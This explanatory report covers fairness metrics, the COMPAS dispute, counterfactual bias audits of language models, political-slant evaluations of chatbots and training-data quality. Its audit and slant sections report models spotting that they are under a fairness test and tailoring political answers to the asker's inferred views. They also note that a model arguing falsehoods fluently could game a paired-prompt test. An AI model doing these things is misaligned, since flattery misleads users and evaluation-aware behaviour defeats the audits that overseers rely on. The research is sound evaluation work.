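One option is to test whether a tool flags the same share of each group, known as equal selection rates, statistical parity or demographic parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers this well suited to employment and university admissions, where law or policy may call for similar proportions. The test doesn't require knowing who was really ill or really qualified, which helps when the records are biased. It suits medicine badly because, if a disease is twice as common in one group, equal flagging will tend to leave more illness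 undetected in that group or alarm more healthy people in the other. A tool could also pass the test by flagging people at random.

Equal error rates mean that the miss rate and the false alarm rate are the same in each group. For patients, the principle is that an ill person's chance of being detected should not depend on her group, and neither should a healthy person's chance of a false alarm. A looser version, called equal opportunity, compares only the miss rates. The screening tool has equal false alarm rates but very unequal miss rates.

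Equal precision, or predictive parity, means that a flag is equally likely to be right whichever group the patient belongs to. Here 67% of flagged patients in group A are ill, compared with 57% in group B, so a doctor who knows only the average for both groups will slightly overestimate the chance that a flagged patient in group B is ill. Calibration is the corresponding requirement for a risk score, and means that patients with the same score are equally likely to be ill in both groups.

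Each of these is reasonable, and it would be natural to ask for all of them. Usually that is impossible.

### Why the measures conflict

Suppose a tool examines *N* patients, of whom a share *p* are ill. Write MR for the miss rate, FAR for the false alarm rate and PPV for precision (the initials stand for "positive predictive value"). The tool flags *p* × (1 − MR) × *N* ill patients and (1 − *p*) × FAR × *N* healthy ones. Dividing the second number by the first gives the number of false alarms per correct flag, which is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Therefore

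(1 − PPV)/PPV = [(1 − *p*) × FAR] / [*p* × (1 − MR)],

and rearranging gives Chouldechova's equation:

FAR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − MR).

The equation holds for any method of sorting people into two classes, including a doctor's judgment. If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different values of *p*, their false alarm rates must differ.

Suppose a tool has a precision of two-thirds and a miss rate of 10% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 10% are ill, and the tool finds 90 of the 100 ill patients. A precision of two-thirds means one false alarm for every two correct flags, so the tool also flags 45 of the 900 healthy people, or 5%. In the second group, 20% are ill, and the tool finds 180 of the 200 ill patients but also flags 90 of the 800 healthy people, or 11.25%. A healthy person in the second group is therefore more than twice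 as likely to get a false alarm.

The developer could bring that false alarm rate back down to 5% without changing the precision, but the miss rate would then have to be 60%. Alternatively, both groups could have a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Precision would then be 67% in the first group and 82% in the second, and the tool would flag 13.5% of the first group and 22% of the second. Only a tool with no misses and no false alarms would have equal precision and equal error rates in both groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for scores. As Chouldechova summarises it, a calibrated score can't also have the same average across the two groups for both the people who turn out to be ill and those who don't.

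In the hospital's test of the screening tool, 10% of patients in each group were ill, so equal precision and equal error rates were mathematically possible. Group B gets worse results because the tool is worse at detecting illness in that group.

### The COMPAS dispute

Researchers worked out these results during an argument about American courts. COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of committing another crime. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, where judges used them in deciding whom to release before trial, and matched them with later arrest records. The reporters counted any score above 4 as higher risk and any new arrest within two years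 as reoffending. That left 7,214 defendants, and the results for the two largest racial groups were as follows.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False alarm rate | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have had a higher-risk score. Northpointe replied that the scores were equally predictive for both races, and that unbiased scoring produces this pattern when the groups' scores are distributed differently. It said the error rates ProPublica had calculated were of "no practical use" to people working in criminal justice.

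Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp published an independent reply, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They reanalysed the data and found that White and Black defendants at the same risk level were rearrested at similar rates: 29% and 35% at low risk, 53% and 56% at medium risk, and 73% and 75% at high risk. They also objected that the scale was designed for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial, and that ProPublica had merged the medium and high categories. They did not endorse COMPAS, but they feared that the story would push courts back to unaided judgment, which research has found to be less accurate.

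ProPublica stood by its findings. It accepted that more Black defendants would get high scores if more of them were arrested again, but answered that a test can look unbiased to a judge and biased to a defendant whom it wrongly labels. (The reply also shows how easily people confuse the measures. At one point it gives 45% as the share of higher-risk Black defendants who were misclassified. In fact 45% is the share of those not arrested again who had been rated higher risk. The share of higher-risk Black defendants who were not arrested again was 37%.)

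*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both sides were right, because they measured different things that cannot both be equal when the groups' underlying rates differ. The paper is right about the arithmetic. Applying Chouldechova's equation to ProPublica's figures shows that, with COMPAS's precision unchanged, equal miss rates would still have left unequal false alarm rates. If COMPAS had missed only 28% of White reoffenders, as it did of Black ones, the false alarm rate for White defendants would have been 32%, well below the 45% for Black defendants.

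Chouldechova argues that which measure should count in a courtroom depends on what follows from a high score. The arithmetic alone doesn't determine it. Suppose a higher-risk label adds a year to a sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, Black defendants would then serve about 11 weeks more on average than White defendants, because their false alarm rate is 21 percentage points higher. Where a high score instead brings help, such as a place on a treatment programme, a miss deprives people of that help. A flag from the screening tool leads to an appointment with a specialist, so the hospital should worry most about unequal miss rates.

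Both sides of the dispute also used arrests to measure crime. If police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a White person for the same conduct, the labels are biased, and so are all the figures in the table, including those that made COMPAS look fair.

### Changing only the name

Calculating error rates requires knowing the right answer for each person, and often nobody does. For example, no record shows which job applicants a language model should have shortlisted. Researchers therefore use counterfactual audits, in which they change one detail about a person, keep everything else the same and see whether the output changes. Economists used this method to test employers before it was applied to language models. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that fictitious résumés they sent to employers in Boston and Chicago received 50% more callbacks with typically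 White names than with typically Black names.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the exercise with 14 language models in place of the employers. They took 6,006 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of candidates for each, making 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. They gave each model one candidate at a time, and it answered "yes" or "no" to offering a telephone interview.

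The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, accepted candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. That gap is larger than the 1.6 points found in a field experiment with 108 large American companies. The model accepted only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. Of the 13 newer models, four showed no clear difference and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points for Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B. Two of those nine results could be due to chance once Gao and colleagues allowed for the number of models tested. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve other models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

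Gao and colleagues count a preference in either direction as a failure of equal treatment. They think developers' later training of the models explains the reversal. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it, and its claim about older models is based on only one model.

Medicine is a harder test because doctors' records contain a known bias. American studies have repeatedly found that patients from racial and ethnic minorities receive less treatment for pain than White patients, and a model trained on medical text could learn to do the same. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Young and Matthews gave cases of patients in pain to 17 models, some at several settings, for a total of 24 configurations. They wrote six of the cases with a language model's help and took 50 from an existing set written by a clinician. Each case appeared with eight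 patient identities, covering four races and both sexes, which the prompt either stated or implied through a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to prescribe an opioid.

Young and Matthews compared each identity with a White man who had the same case. They made 1,386 comparisons, of which about 70 would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. After they corrected for the number of tests, no difference was significant. Every difference in pain ratings was also statistically equivalent to zero, within a margin of one point on the scale. The evidence on opioids is less conclusive, because the data from the first part of the study, which covered four models, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. Depending on the model, the same White man received the higher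 opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

The study also measured how often a model changes its answer when the same prompt is repeated. Without this baseline, auditors can mistake random variation for discrimination. For example, changing the name in a prompt might alter 10% of a model's decisions, but repeating the original prompt might also alter 10%.

Other medical audits have found large differences. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes one by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, with 32 versions of each case, and collected over 1.7 million outputs. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for others, and recommended urgent care or invasive procedures more often for patients described as Black or homeless. The two audits don't contradict each other, because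 they tested different models, decisions and identities. For the same reason, a hospital can't treat an audit that found no differences on pain as evidence about psychiatric referrals.

### What these audits miss

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways to signal who a user is: names, dialect, earlier conversations and an explicit label such as "Black male". The researchers sent 14.8 million prompts to three models asking for advice on health, salaries and the law. Names and earlier conversations produced almost no average difference between Black and White users, while dialect and explicit labels often did. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some signals appeared to favour Black users and others White users. The type of signal affected the answers more than the race it indicated. An audit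 that uses only names could therefore miss a model that treats people differently because of their dialect.

Models can also recognise that they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, made 40,726 requests to five recent models about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a difference that remained after statistical correction. In one format, a model ranked four copies of the same application under names suggesting four races. The models declared a tie every time, and when asked in an open question what such a request was for, they usually identified it as a test of fairness or bias. Recognising the test may have influenced their answers, but they also declared a tie every time the copies differed only in something irrelevant, such as a hobby, so the ties are not evidence of how the models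 treat race.

Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the test by mixing applications of different quality, and almost no model then described it as a fairness test. They still found no racial difference. The order of the list had the clearest effect. The first candidate gained about a tenth of a place, at least as much as any racial group gained or lost. For hiring, but not for lending or triage, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study.

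Counterfactual audits have a more basic limitation that better disguises would not fix. They detect whether a system treats identical cases differently, but the screening tool has a different fault. If the illness looks different on the scans of group B's patients, or their clinic has an older scanner, changing the group recorded on a scan will change nothing, and the tool may not even receive that record. It would pass the audit and still miss 40% of the ill patients in group B. Only comparing its outputs with the patients' true condition reveals the problem. A hospital that uses a language model to read referral letters should therefore run both kinds of test.

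### Remedies and their cost

The best remedy depends on the cause. For example, if group B's clinic has a faulty scanner, the hospital should replace it. Developers can also apply remedies before, during or after training.

Reweighting acts on the training data. If group A supplies four times as many ill patients as group B, the developer can count each of group B's four times, so that errors on the two groups matter equally in training. Constrained training changes the goal itself. Instead of minimising error alone, the software might minimise

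error + λ × |MR_A − MR_B|,

where the last term is the gap between the two miss rates and the developer chooses λ to set how heavily the gap counts. Another version trains a second model to guess a patient's group from the first model's output, and adjusts the first until the guesses fail. The simplest method leaves the model alone and gives each group its own threshold for a flag. The hospital must then know each patient's group and treat two people with the same score differently, which anti-discrimination law may restrict.

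Suppose the tool's scores are too low for group B, and the hospital lowers that group's threshold to make the tool fairer. The tool now finds 150 of the group's 200 ill patients instead of 120, but raises 240 false alarms instead of 90. Accuracy falls from 91.5% to 85.5% in group B and from 93.9% to 92.7% overall. But if a miss is again counted as nine times as bad as a false alarm, the harm in group B also falls, from 810 units to 690.

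The tool now misses 10% of ill patients in group A and 25% in group B. The hospital could make these rates equal by raising group A's threshold until the tool misses 25% of ill patients in both groups. It would then miss 200 people in group A instead of 80, and nobody in group B would be better off. Even if the change removed all 360 of group A's false alarms, the 120 extra misses would do three times as much harm as the change prevented. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and give a similar example about lung cancer.

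Software told to equalise two rates while keeping accuracy high may well make that change, though no sensible doctor would. Accuracy falls least when the software alters the decisions the model is least sure about, and both groups contain some of these. Reversing uncertain decisions to raise the worse-off group's rate and lower the other's therefore closes the gap with less loss of accuracy than raising the worse-off group's rate to match. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and in both the gap closed partly because results for the better-off group got worse. They also cite research on image recognition in which most fairness methods reduced the average detection rate for every group. Developers can easily overlook these declines because fairness reports often give only the size of the gap.

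Evidence on how much harm the remedies do is mixed. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on 44 tasks using tables of data about people, such as predicting who will repay a loan. Depending on the method, the share of deserving people who got the favourable result rose substantially for disadvantaged groups in 22% to 88% of tasks, and fell substantially for advantaged groups in 25% to 63%. Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum pattern. It differs from levelling down because disadvantaged groups do gain, and it may be unavoidable where jobs or loans are limited.

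The losses may be avoidable where there is no fixed limit. Chen and colleagues also applied the best method only to the disadvantaged groups. Those groups still gained, the others kept what they had, and overall accuracy was about the same as when the method was applied to everyone. The share of people receiving the favourable result rose by only about one percentage point. They call this finding preliminary.

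*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared methods for reducing bias on seven image data sets and found that no method was best on all of them. Carefully tuned ordinary training often did as well as methods designed for fairness. Data augmentation, which adds randomly altered copies of the training images, improved both fairness and accuracy on several data sets. The trade-off between fairness and accuracy was largest for methods that add a fairness penalty during training, as in the formula above. A developer who reports that improving fairness reduced accuracy may have started from a poorly trained model or used a crude method.

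Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum standard for every group instead of requiring equality. The hospital might insist that the tool miss no more than 15% of ill patients in any group. The tool already meets that standard for Group A, so the hospital would have no reason to make that group's results worse. But it misses 40% of ill patients in Group B, so the hospital would not use it until the supplier improved it or the hospital found a threshold that met the standard without too many false alarms.

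## Testing language models for political slant

Political slant needs its own tests because many political questions, such as whether abortion should be legal or how many immigrants a country should admit, have no agreed answer to count errors against. A model could also pass every test for group bias and still write better speeches for one party than for the other.

### Questionnaires

The oldest method is to give the model a political questionnaire written for people. One such questionnaire, the Political Compass Test, has 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The answers place the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Most studies have put language models on the libertarian left.

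The result depends heavily on how the tester asks the questions. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the test in 300 versions to eight freely downloadable models, varying the language, the instructions and the answer format. Most of the models leaned towards the libertarian left on average, but all three factors shifted the scores considerably. A model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would score 4.36 out of 10 towards authoritarian, whatever the statements said. Random answers average out at the centre, where the smallest model scored, so a centrist score can mean that a model has not understood the questions.

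Models' answers also depend on who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models three questionnaires, including 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. The models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans on 70–77% of these questions. That figure fell to 14–43% when the prompt began by saying that the asker was a conservative Republican, and rose to 85–93% when it said the asker was a progressive Democrat. When the models were asked which answer an unidentified asker wanted to hear, they chose the Democratic one 75% of the time, and they usually assumed that the person was a researcher or pollster.

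Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that questionnaires partly measure sycophancy, a tendency to give users the answers they seem to want. They add that the models that started furthest left moved the most to the right. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if all the models end up in about the same place, those that started further left must move further. But the experiment does show that a model's default score poorly predicts its answers to a user who has mentioned her politics.

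### Paired prompts

Another method tests whether a model helps both political sides equally, rather than what opinions it expresses. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Both requests in a pair are for the same kind of help, but they take opposite political sides. The tasks range from persuasive essays to jokes.

According to eWeek's *Anthropic*, one of the prompts asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, strengthens healthcare. Suppose the paired prompt asks it to argue that the Act weakens healthcare, and the model answers each in three paragraphs. In the first answer, it argues that more people have insurance, insurers can no longer refuse those who are already ill, and more poor adults qualify for public cover. In the second, it discusses higher premiums for people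 without subsidies, a narrower choice of doctors and the cost to taxpayers. Both answers cite figures of similar quality. Another language model, used as a grader, compares their depth, engagement and evidence, and passes the pair.

The pair would fail if the second answer were a few bullet points, or said only that healthcare is complicated and people disagree. Two other measures are how often answers acknowledge opposing views and how often the model refuses to answer. The grader does not check whether the figures are true, so two essays with equally false figures could pass.

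Anthropic tested its own models and competitors' models for even-handedness, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic ran Claude with standing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no standing instructions. Crude favouritism seems unlikely, since two competitors scored higher than both Claude models. Anthropic published the prompts and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test, and it has also reported on even-handedness for later models.

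*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), by Phan, Kim and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, used GPT-5.5 as the grader. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, GPT-5.5 90% and Grok 4.3 53%. Grok had scored 96% in an earlier test, and the apparent fall could come from the newer model, the different grader or the settings.

Phan and colleagues also built their own test, which uses 50 pairs of topics such as socialism and capitalism. It scores tone and helpfulness separately, because a model can look balanced by hedging everything, or look helpful by adopting whatever slant the user requests. GPT-5.5 scored 76% for helpfulness but 38% for consistency of tone. It listed ten harms when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered narrower criticisms of particular laws and movements.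 Anthropic's instructions to be even-handed raised Claude's score for consistency of tone but lowered its helpfulness score by about as much.

### Grading answers to open questions

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that grades each answer separately. Its roughly 500 questions cover 100 topics, with five questions per topic that range from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. One question on immigration asks neutrally about the border's role in security and the economy, while another says the country is being invaded and asks why the army isn't responding. The "thinking" version of GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

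OpenAI's test scores models from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity most. OpenAI tested only its own models, with its own grader, and published only ten sample questions and a simplified version of the grading instructions, which is too little for outsiders to repeat the test.

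OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most of those answers have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers would be higher. If one answer in 1,000 were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 10% of political answers were biased.

### Ratings by users

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured slant by asking users. In their study, 10,007 Americans compared unlabelled answers from 24 models on 30 political topics (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. On 18 of the 30 questions, users saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning, according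 to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Simply telling the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant.

People with strong opinions tend to see even neutral coverage as hostile to their side, so complaints from Republicans alone would prove little. Reports from Democrats who saw a lean in their own favour are stronger evidence, because this tendency would push them the other way.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected a larger set of ratings in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They asked 7,434 Americans where they stood on issues such as gun control and abortion, then showed them answers without naming the model. Four of the five models got more approval from the liberal side of an issue than from the conservative side. The fifth, Grok 4.1, got nearly equal but rather low approval from both.

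### The same models under different tests

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used role-play. A model might be told that its city has become a sanctuary for immigrants, and then face growing pressure to take a side. Three other models graded the values the model expressed. The table compares the results with those of the other methods, though the model versions tested differ between columns.

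| Model family | Even-handed pairs (Anthropic) | Political Compass, centre 0, limit 2 (Törnberg and Schimmel) | Role-play, centre 0, limit 100 (Khetan and Khetan) | Liberal / conservative approval out of 100 (Stray and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 94–95% | 1.1–1.2 left | 25 left | 70 / 64 |
| Gemini | 97% | 1.2 left | 28 left | 69 / 62 |
| GPT | 89% | 1.1–1.2 left | 29 left | 72 / 60 |
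| Grok | 96% | not tested | 8 right | 61 / 60 |
| Llama | 66% | 0.4 left | 39 left | 70 / 59 |

Llama 4 Maverick was the least even-handed model in Anthropic's test and the closest to the centre on the Political Compass. Both results can be right, because choosing moderate answers on a questionnaire is a different task from writing equally good essays for two parties. Paired prompts are the most relevant test for a parliament choosing a drafting tool for its members. Grok's political position is especially uncertain. Its role-play score was too variable to distinguish from zero, and *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites some earlier evaluations that put Grok with the left-leaning majority and others that found it the only right-leaning model of eight.

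The choice of grader also changes the scores. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) applied Anthropic's procedure to 11 models. Its three graders passed between 85.9% and 97.2% of the same pairs, though they agreed on which topics were worst. Anthropic found that Claude and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs when grading, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. The two models differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

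Graders can also agree because they share a political slant. Khetan and Khetan's graders scored a deliberately balanced answer 15.5 points left of centre on average. If that score were the true centre, Claude would be about 9 points to the left instead of 25, and Grok would be 23 points to the right. One control answer is weak evidence, but *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) also found that models often label neutral news articles as left-leaning. Testers should therefore use graders from several developers and try them on answers that people from both parties consider balanced.

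Most of these tests were in English. Amayuelas and colleagues had each model write supportive, opposing and neutral passages on 14 topics in 16 languages, then measured where the neutral passages fell between the supportive and opposing ones. Of the variation they could attribute to language, topic or model, language accounted for 62% and the model for 12%. Small changes in the wording of the request accounted for a far larger share of the total variation.

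### Whether neutrality is possible

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that a model cannot avoid taking some kind of position on any political topic, and that even silence can favour a side. Whoever evaluates the answer cannot avoid taking a position either, and the models learn from text that people wrote and selected. The paper still recommends approximating neutrality, for example by presenting several reasonable views.

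Part of the dispute is about which kind of neutrality people mean. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) notes that the philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and thought neutrality of effect was impossible. A chatbot that explains a tax proposal accurately will change some minds, probably not equally in both directions. Stray and colleagues point out that a chatbot that never persuaded anyone would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's mind.

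A useful test doesn't need neutrality of effect. Another philosopher, Joseph Raz, held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and a model that helps both sides in 95% of pairs is more even-handed than one that does so in 66% of the same pairs. Stray and colleagues give the most exact target. Write *s*₁ and *s*₂ for the approval an answer gets from the two sides of an issue. Discard any answer if another does better with one side and at least as well with the other. From those left, choose the answer with the smallest

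|*s*₁ − *s*₂|.

The first step matters because an answer that everybody dislikes also gets equal approval. Grok's usual answers scored 61 and 60, while answers GPT-5.4 wrote with one short paragraph for each side scored 69 and 68. Readers approved of the GPT-5.4 answers only slightly less than of answers written entirely from their own side, except on abortion, where conservative approval was 26 points lower.

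This definition still requires someone to choose the issues and decide who counts as a side, and those choices can change the result substantially. The models tested by Amayuelas and colleagues treated 85.5% of pairs evenly overall, but only 60–75% on gender, immigration and climate change, so a test limited to those three topics would have made every model look worse. Phan and colleagues pair Islam, as a left-coded topic, with Christianity, as a right-coded one, but a critic could reasonably say that a minority religion and a majority one are not equivalent. The sceptics are right that no midpoint is free of judgement, but testers should keep measuring and publish the topics and pairings with the score, just as they should report a miss rate with its threshold.

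### When the evidence favours one side

US federal purchasing rules require both truth-seeking and neutrality, but the two can conflict. Stray and colleagues mostly avoided this conflict by asking about values, such as whether to support a carbon tax, rather than facts, such as whether the climate is changing.

A tester might request one essay arguing that human activity has caused most recent warming and another arguing that it has not. Anthropic's grader checks whether the evidence in both is similarly strong, but a model could achieve that only by exaggerating the second case or weakening the first. If the model adds a correction to the second essay, the pair looks uneven, and Phan and colleagues list selective caveats among the signs of bias. If ten of the 100 pairs in a test were like this, an honest model might score no more than 90%, while one that argued falsehoods fluently could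 score 100%.

Developers' own rules make exceptions for such cases. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, and OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) counts false equivalence between strongly and weakly supported claims as a failure of neutrality, and the rules in *NewsBench* (2026) require a model to correct a loaded premise without overcorrecting. These rules are sensible, but applying them requires someone to decide which questions the evidence has settled.

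Slant scores alone cannot show how much of a model's lean reflects the facts. Amayuelas and colleagues found that models hedged more when arguing against a position than for it, and climate change was among the least balanced topics. The science may justify some of the extra hedging there, though some may be slant. Phan and colleagues cite research by Fulay and colleagues in which training models to be truthful made them lean left. The facts may have favoured the left on the issues tested, or the training examples may have been slanted.

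Stray and colleagues expect that seeking approval from both sides will favour the truth, because people object to misleading arguments from their opponents. They have not tested this, and it could fail where many people on one side believe something false, since an accurate answer would lose that side's approval.

Testing accuracy and balance separately is safer. For a carbon tax, a tester can check claims about emissions and prices against the evidence, then ask whether the model explains each side's priorities equally well. Facts and values are not always this easy to separate, because people also disagree about which sources to believe. The essay denying that humans caused most recent warming could reasonably pass if it fairly presents the arguments that supporters of that view make and invents no evidence, even if it is less convincing than the essay it is paired with.

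## Checking the training data

In practice, the hospital can compare the screening tool's flags only with its own records, rather than with each patient's true condition as assumed so far. The tool's developers probably trained it on similar records, so an illness that doctors failed to recognise may be missing from both the training data and the test set.

Suppose nobody ever diagnosed the 80 ill patients in group B whom the tool missed. The records list them as healthy, so group B appears to have 120 ill patients instead of 200, and the tool appears to have found all of them.

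| | Against true condition | Against the records |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 93.9% | 94.7% |
| Overall miss rate | 16% | 8.7% |
| Miss rate, group A | 10% | 10% |
| Miss rate, group B | 40% | 0% |
| Precision, group B | 57% | 57% |
| Share of group B who are ill | 10% | 6% |

Accuracy goes up, and the tool now seems to serve group B better than group A. Trying to correct this apparent bias would harm group B. A developer who wanted equal miss rates might raise group B's threshold until the tool missed 10% of the group's recorded illnesses. The tool would then miss 12 patients on top of the 80 it already misses, a total of 92, or 46% of the ill patients in group B.

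The tool and the records could easily be wrong about the same people. If the disease looks fainter on group B's scans, doctors will tend to overlook it, and a tool that learns from their labels will overlook it too. A hospital that sends only the patients the tool flags to a specialist will also rarely discover illness in the others. When the mistakes coincide in this way, they make the tool look better than it is. In the earlier example of 90 ill patients recorded as healthy, the mistakes in the records were unrelated to the tool's mistakes and made its precision look worse than it was.

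To check the records, the hospital needs evidence from outside them, such as a more reliable examination of some patients recorded as not ill. Testing more patients against the same records would not help. If the hospital re-examined 100 of the 1,790 patients in group B whom neither the tool nor the records identified as ill, it would expect to find four or five ill people and would have only about a 1% chance of finding none. The low recorded rate of illness in group B is a reason to check, though the disease could also be rarer in that group.

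### Data quality and data trustworthiness

ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)*, the ISO/IEC 5259 series, provides terms for these checks. Part 2, published in November 2024, has measures for 23 characteristics of data, including accuracy, completeness, credibility, currentness, traceability, balance and representativeness. ISO says Part 2 is meant to help organisations assess and report on data quality. None of the 23 characteristics mentions tampering or machine-generated data by name, but credibility and traceability are relevant to both.

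High scores on such measures do not make a system trustworthy. *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reviews 27 studies of AI in vehicles, industrial equipment and similar machines, and distinguishes data quality, data trustworthiness and system trustworthiness. Data quality consists of measurable properties, such as the share of missing values. Data trustworthiness is the extent to which verifiable evidence justifies relying on the data for a particular task at a particular time. System trustworthiness also depends on the model, the software, the equipment and the people who oversee it. A system with good data can still fail because of faulty software, and a system with bad data can avoid causing harm if it detects the problem and stops safely.

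The review identified 16 kinds of data problem and found that research on them is uneven. Ten studies dealt with inputs unlike anything in the training data, but only three dealt with labels and four with duplicates. No study followed data from collection through to use. This matters because monitoring software often checks new data against the training data, so it may treat a fault in the training data as normal.

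The same researchers interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations, mostly in the car industry, for a companion study, *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026). The sample is too small to show how common a problem is, but the practitioners described in detail how the checks work and where they fail.

### Origin and permission

To check the data's origin, a developer records where each item came from, who labelled it and any changes made since. An auditor can then pick some items at random and try to trace them back. People usually notice gaps in these records when something else goes wrong and nobody can find the cause. In Gopinath and colleagues' interviews, practitioners described teams that each looked after one source, model or check, with nobody responsible for the whole chain. A fault could therefore pass through several stages that each looked correct.

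Data can be wrong even when its history is complete. A hospital may know which doctor recorded a patient as healthy, on which day and from which scan, but the doctor may still have been wrong.

Permission to use data depends on licences, contracts and consent. One interviewee who works on language models accepts only text that has a permissive licence or is covered by a contract, but also spoke of the "impossibility of knowing what is legal data and what's illegal data" at the scale these models need. A missing licence can make a system unreliable as a long-term purchase even if its training data is labelled correctly, because the supplier may have to withdraw the system.

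Deleting a person's record also does not undo its effect on a model that has already learned from it. Another interviewee gave the example of a straight line fitted to a set of points. If one person's point is removed afterwards, the line still predicts that person's value. The developer would have to refit the line without the point, which is easy for a line but very expensive for a large model.

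### Whether the labels are correct

The basic method is to have a second expert label a random sample of examples without seeing the original labels. If the expert finds 12 errors in 400 labels, the error rate is about 3%, with a margin of error of roughly 1.7 percentage points. The hospital should do this separately for each group and each clinic. Two doctors trained in the same way may make the same mistakes, so the hospital should check the labels against a better test where one exists, such as a biopsy or the patient's condition a year later.

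Experts can't recheck millions of labels. In an interview with Gopinath and colleagues, an engineer described a shortcut for finding errors in labelled recordings of roads. The engineer's team trains a model on all the labels, including the wrong ones, and then runs it on the same data. Where the model's output is unusually far from the label, the label is often wrong, and people correct these errors before the next round of training.

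Using a model to choose which labels to recheck finds far more errors than people could find unaided, but it misses wrong labels that match the model's output. This happens in group B, where the model has learned the doctors' mistake. Developers who use this method should therefore also recheck some labels at random.

Wrong labels often show up as cases where the model predicts, with high confidence, something different from the recorded label, especially if these cases cluster around one clinic or one labeller. If the model makes the same error as the label, there may be no sign of it.

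### What the labels stand for

A label can be recorded perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. A well-known case comes from American healthcare, where hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The software gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically identified those in the top 3% for its programme.

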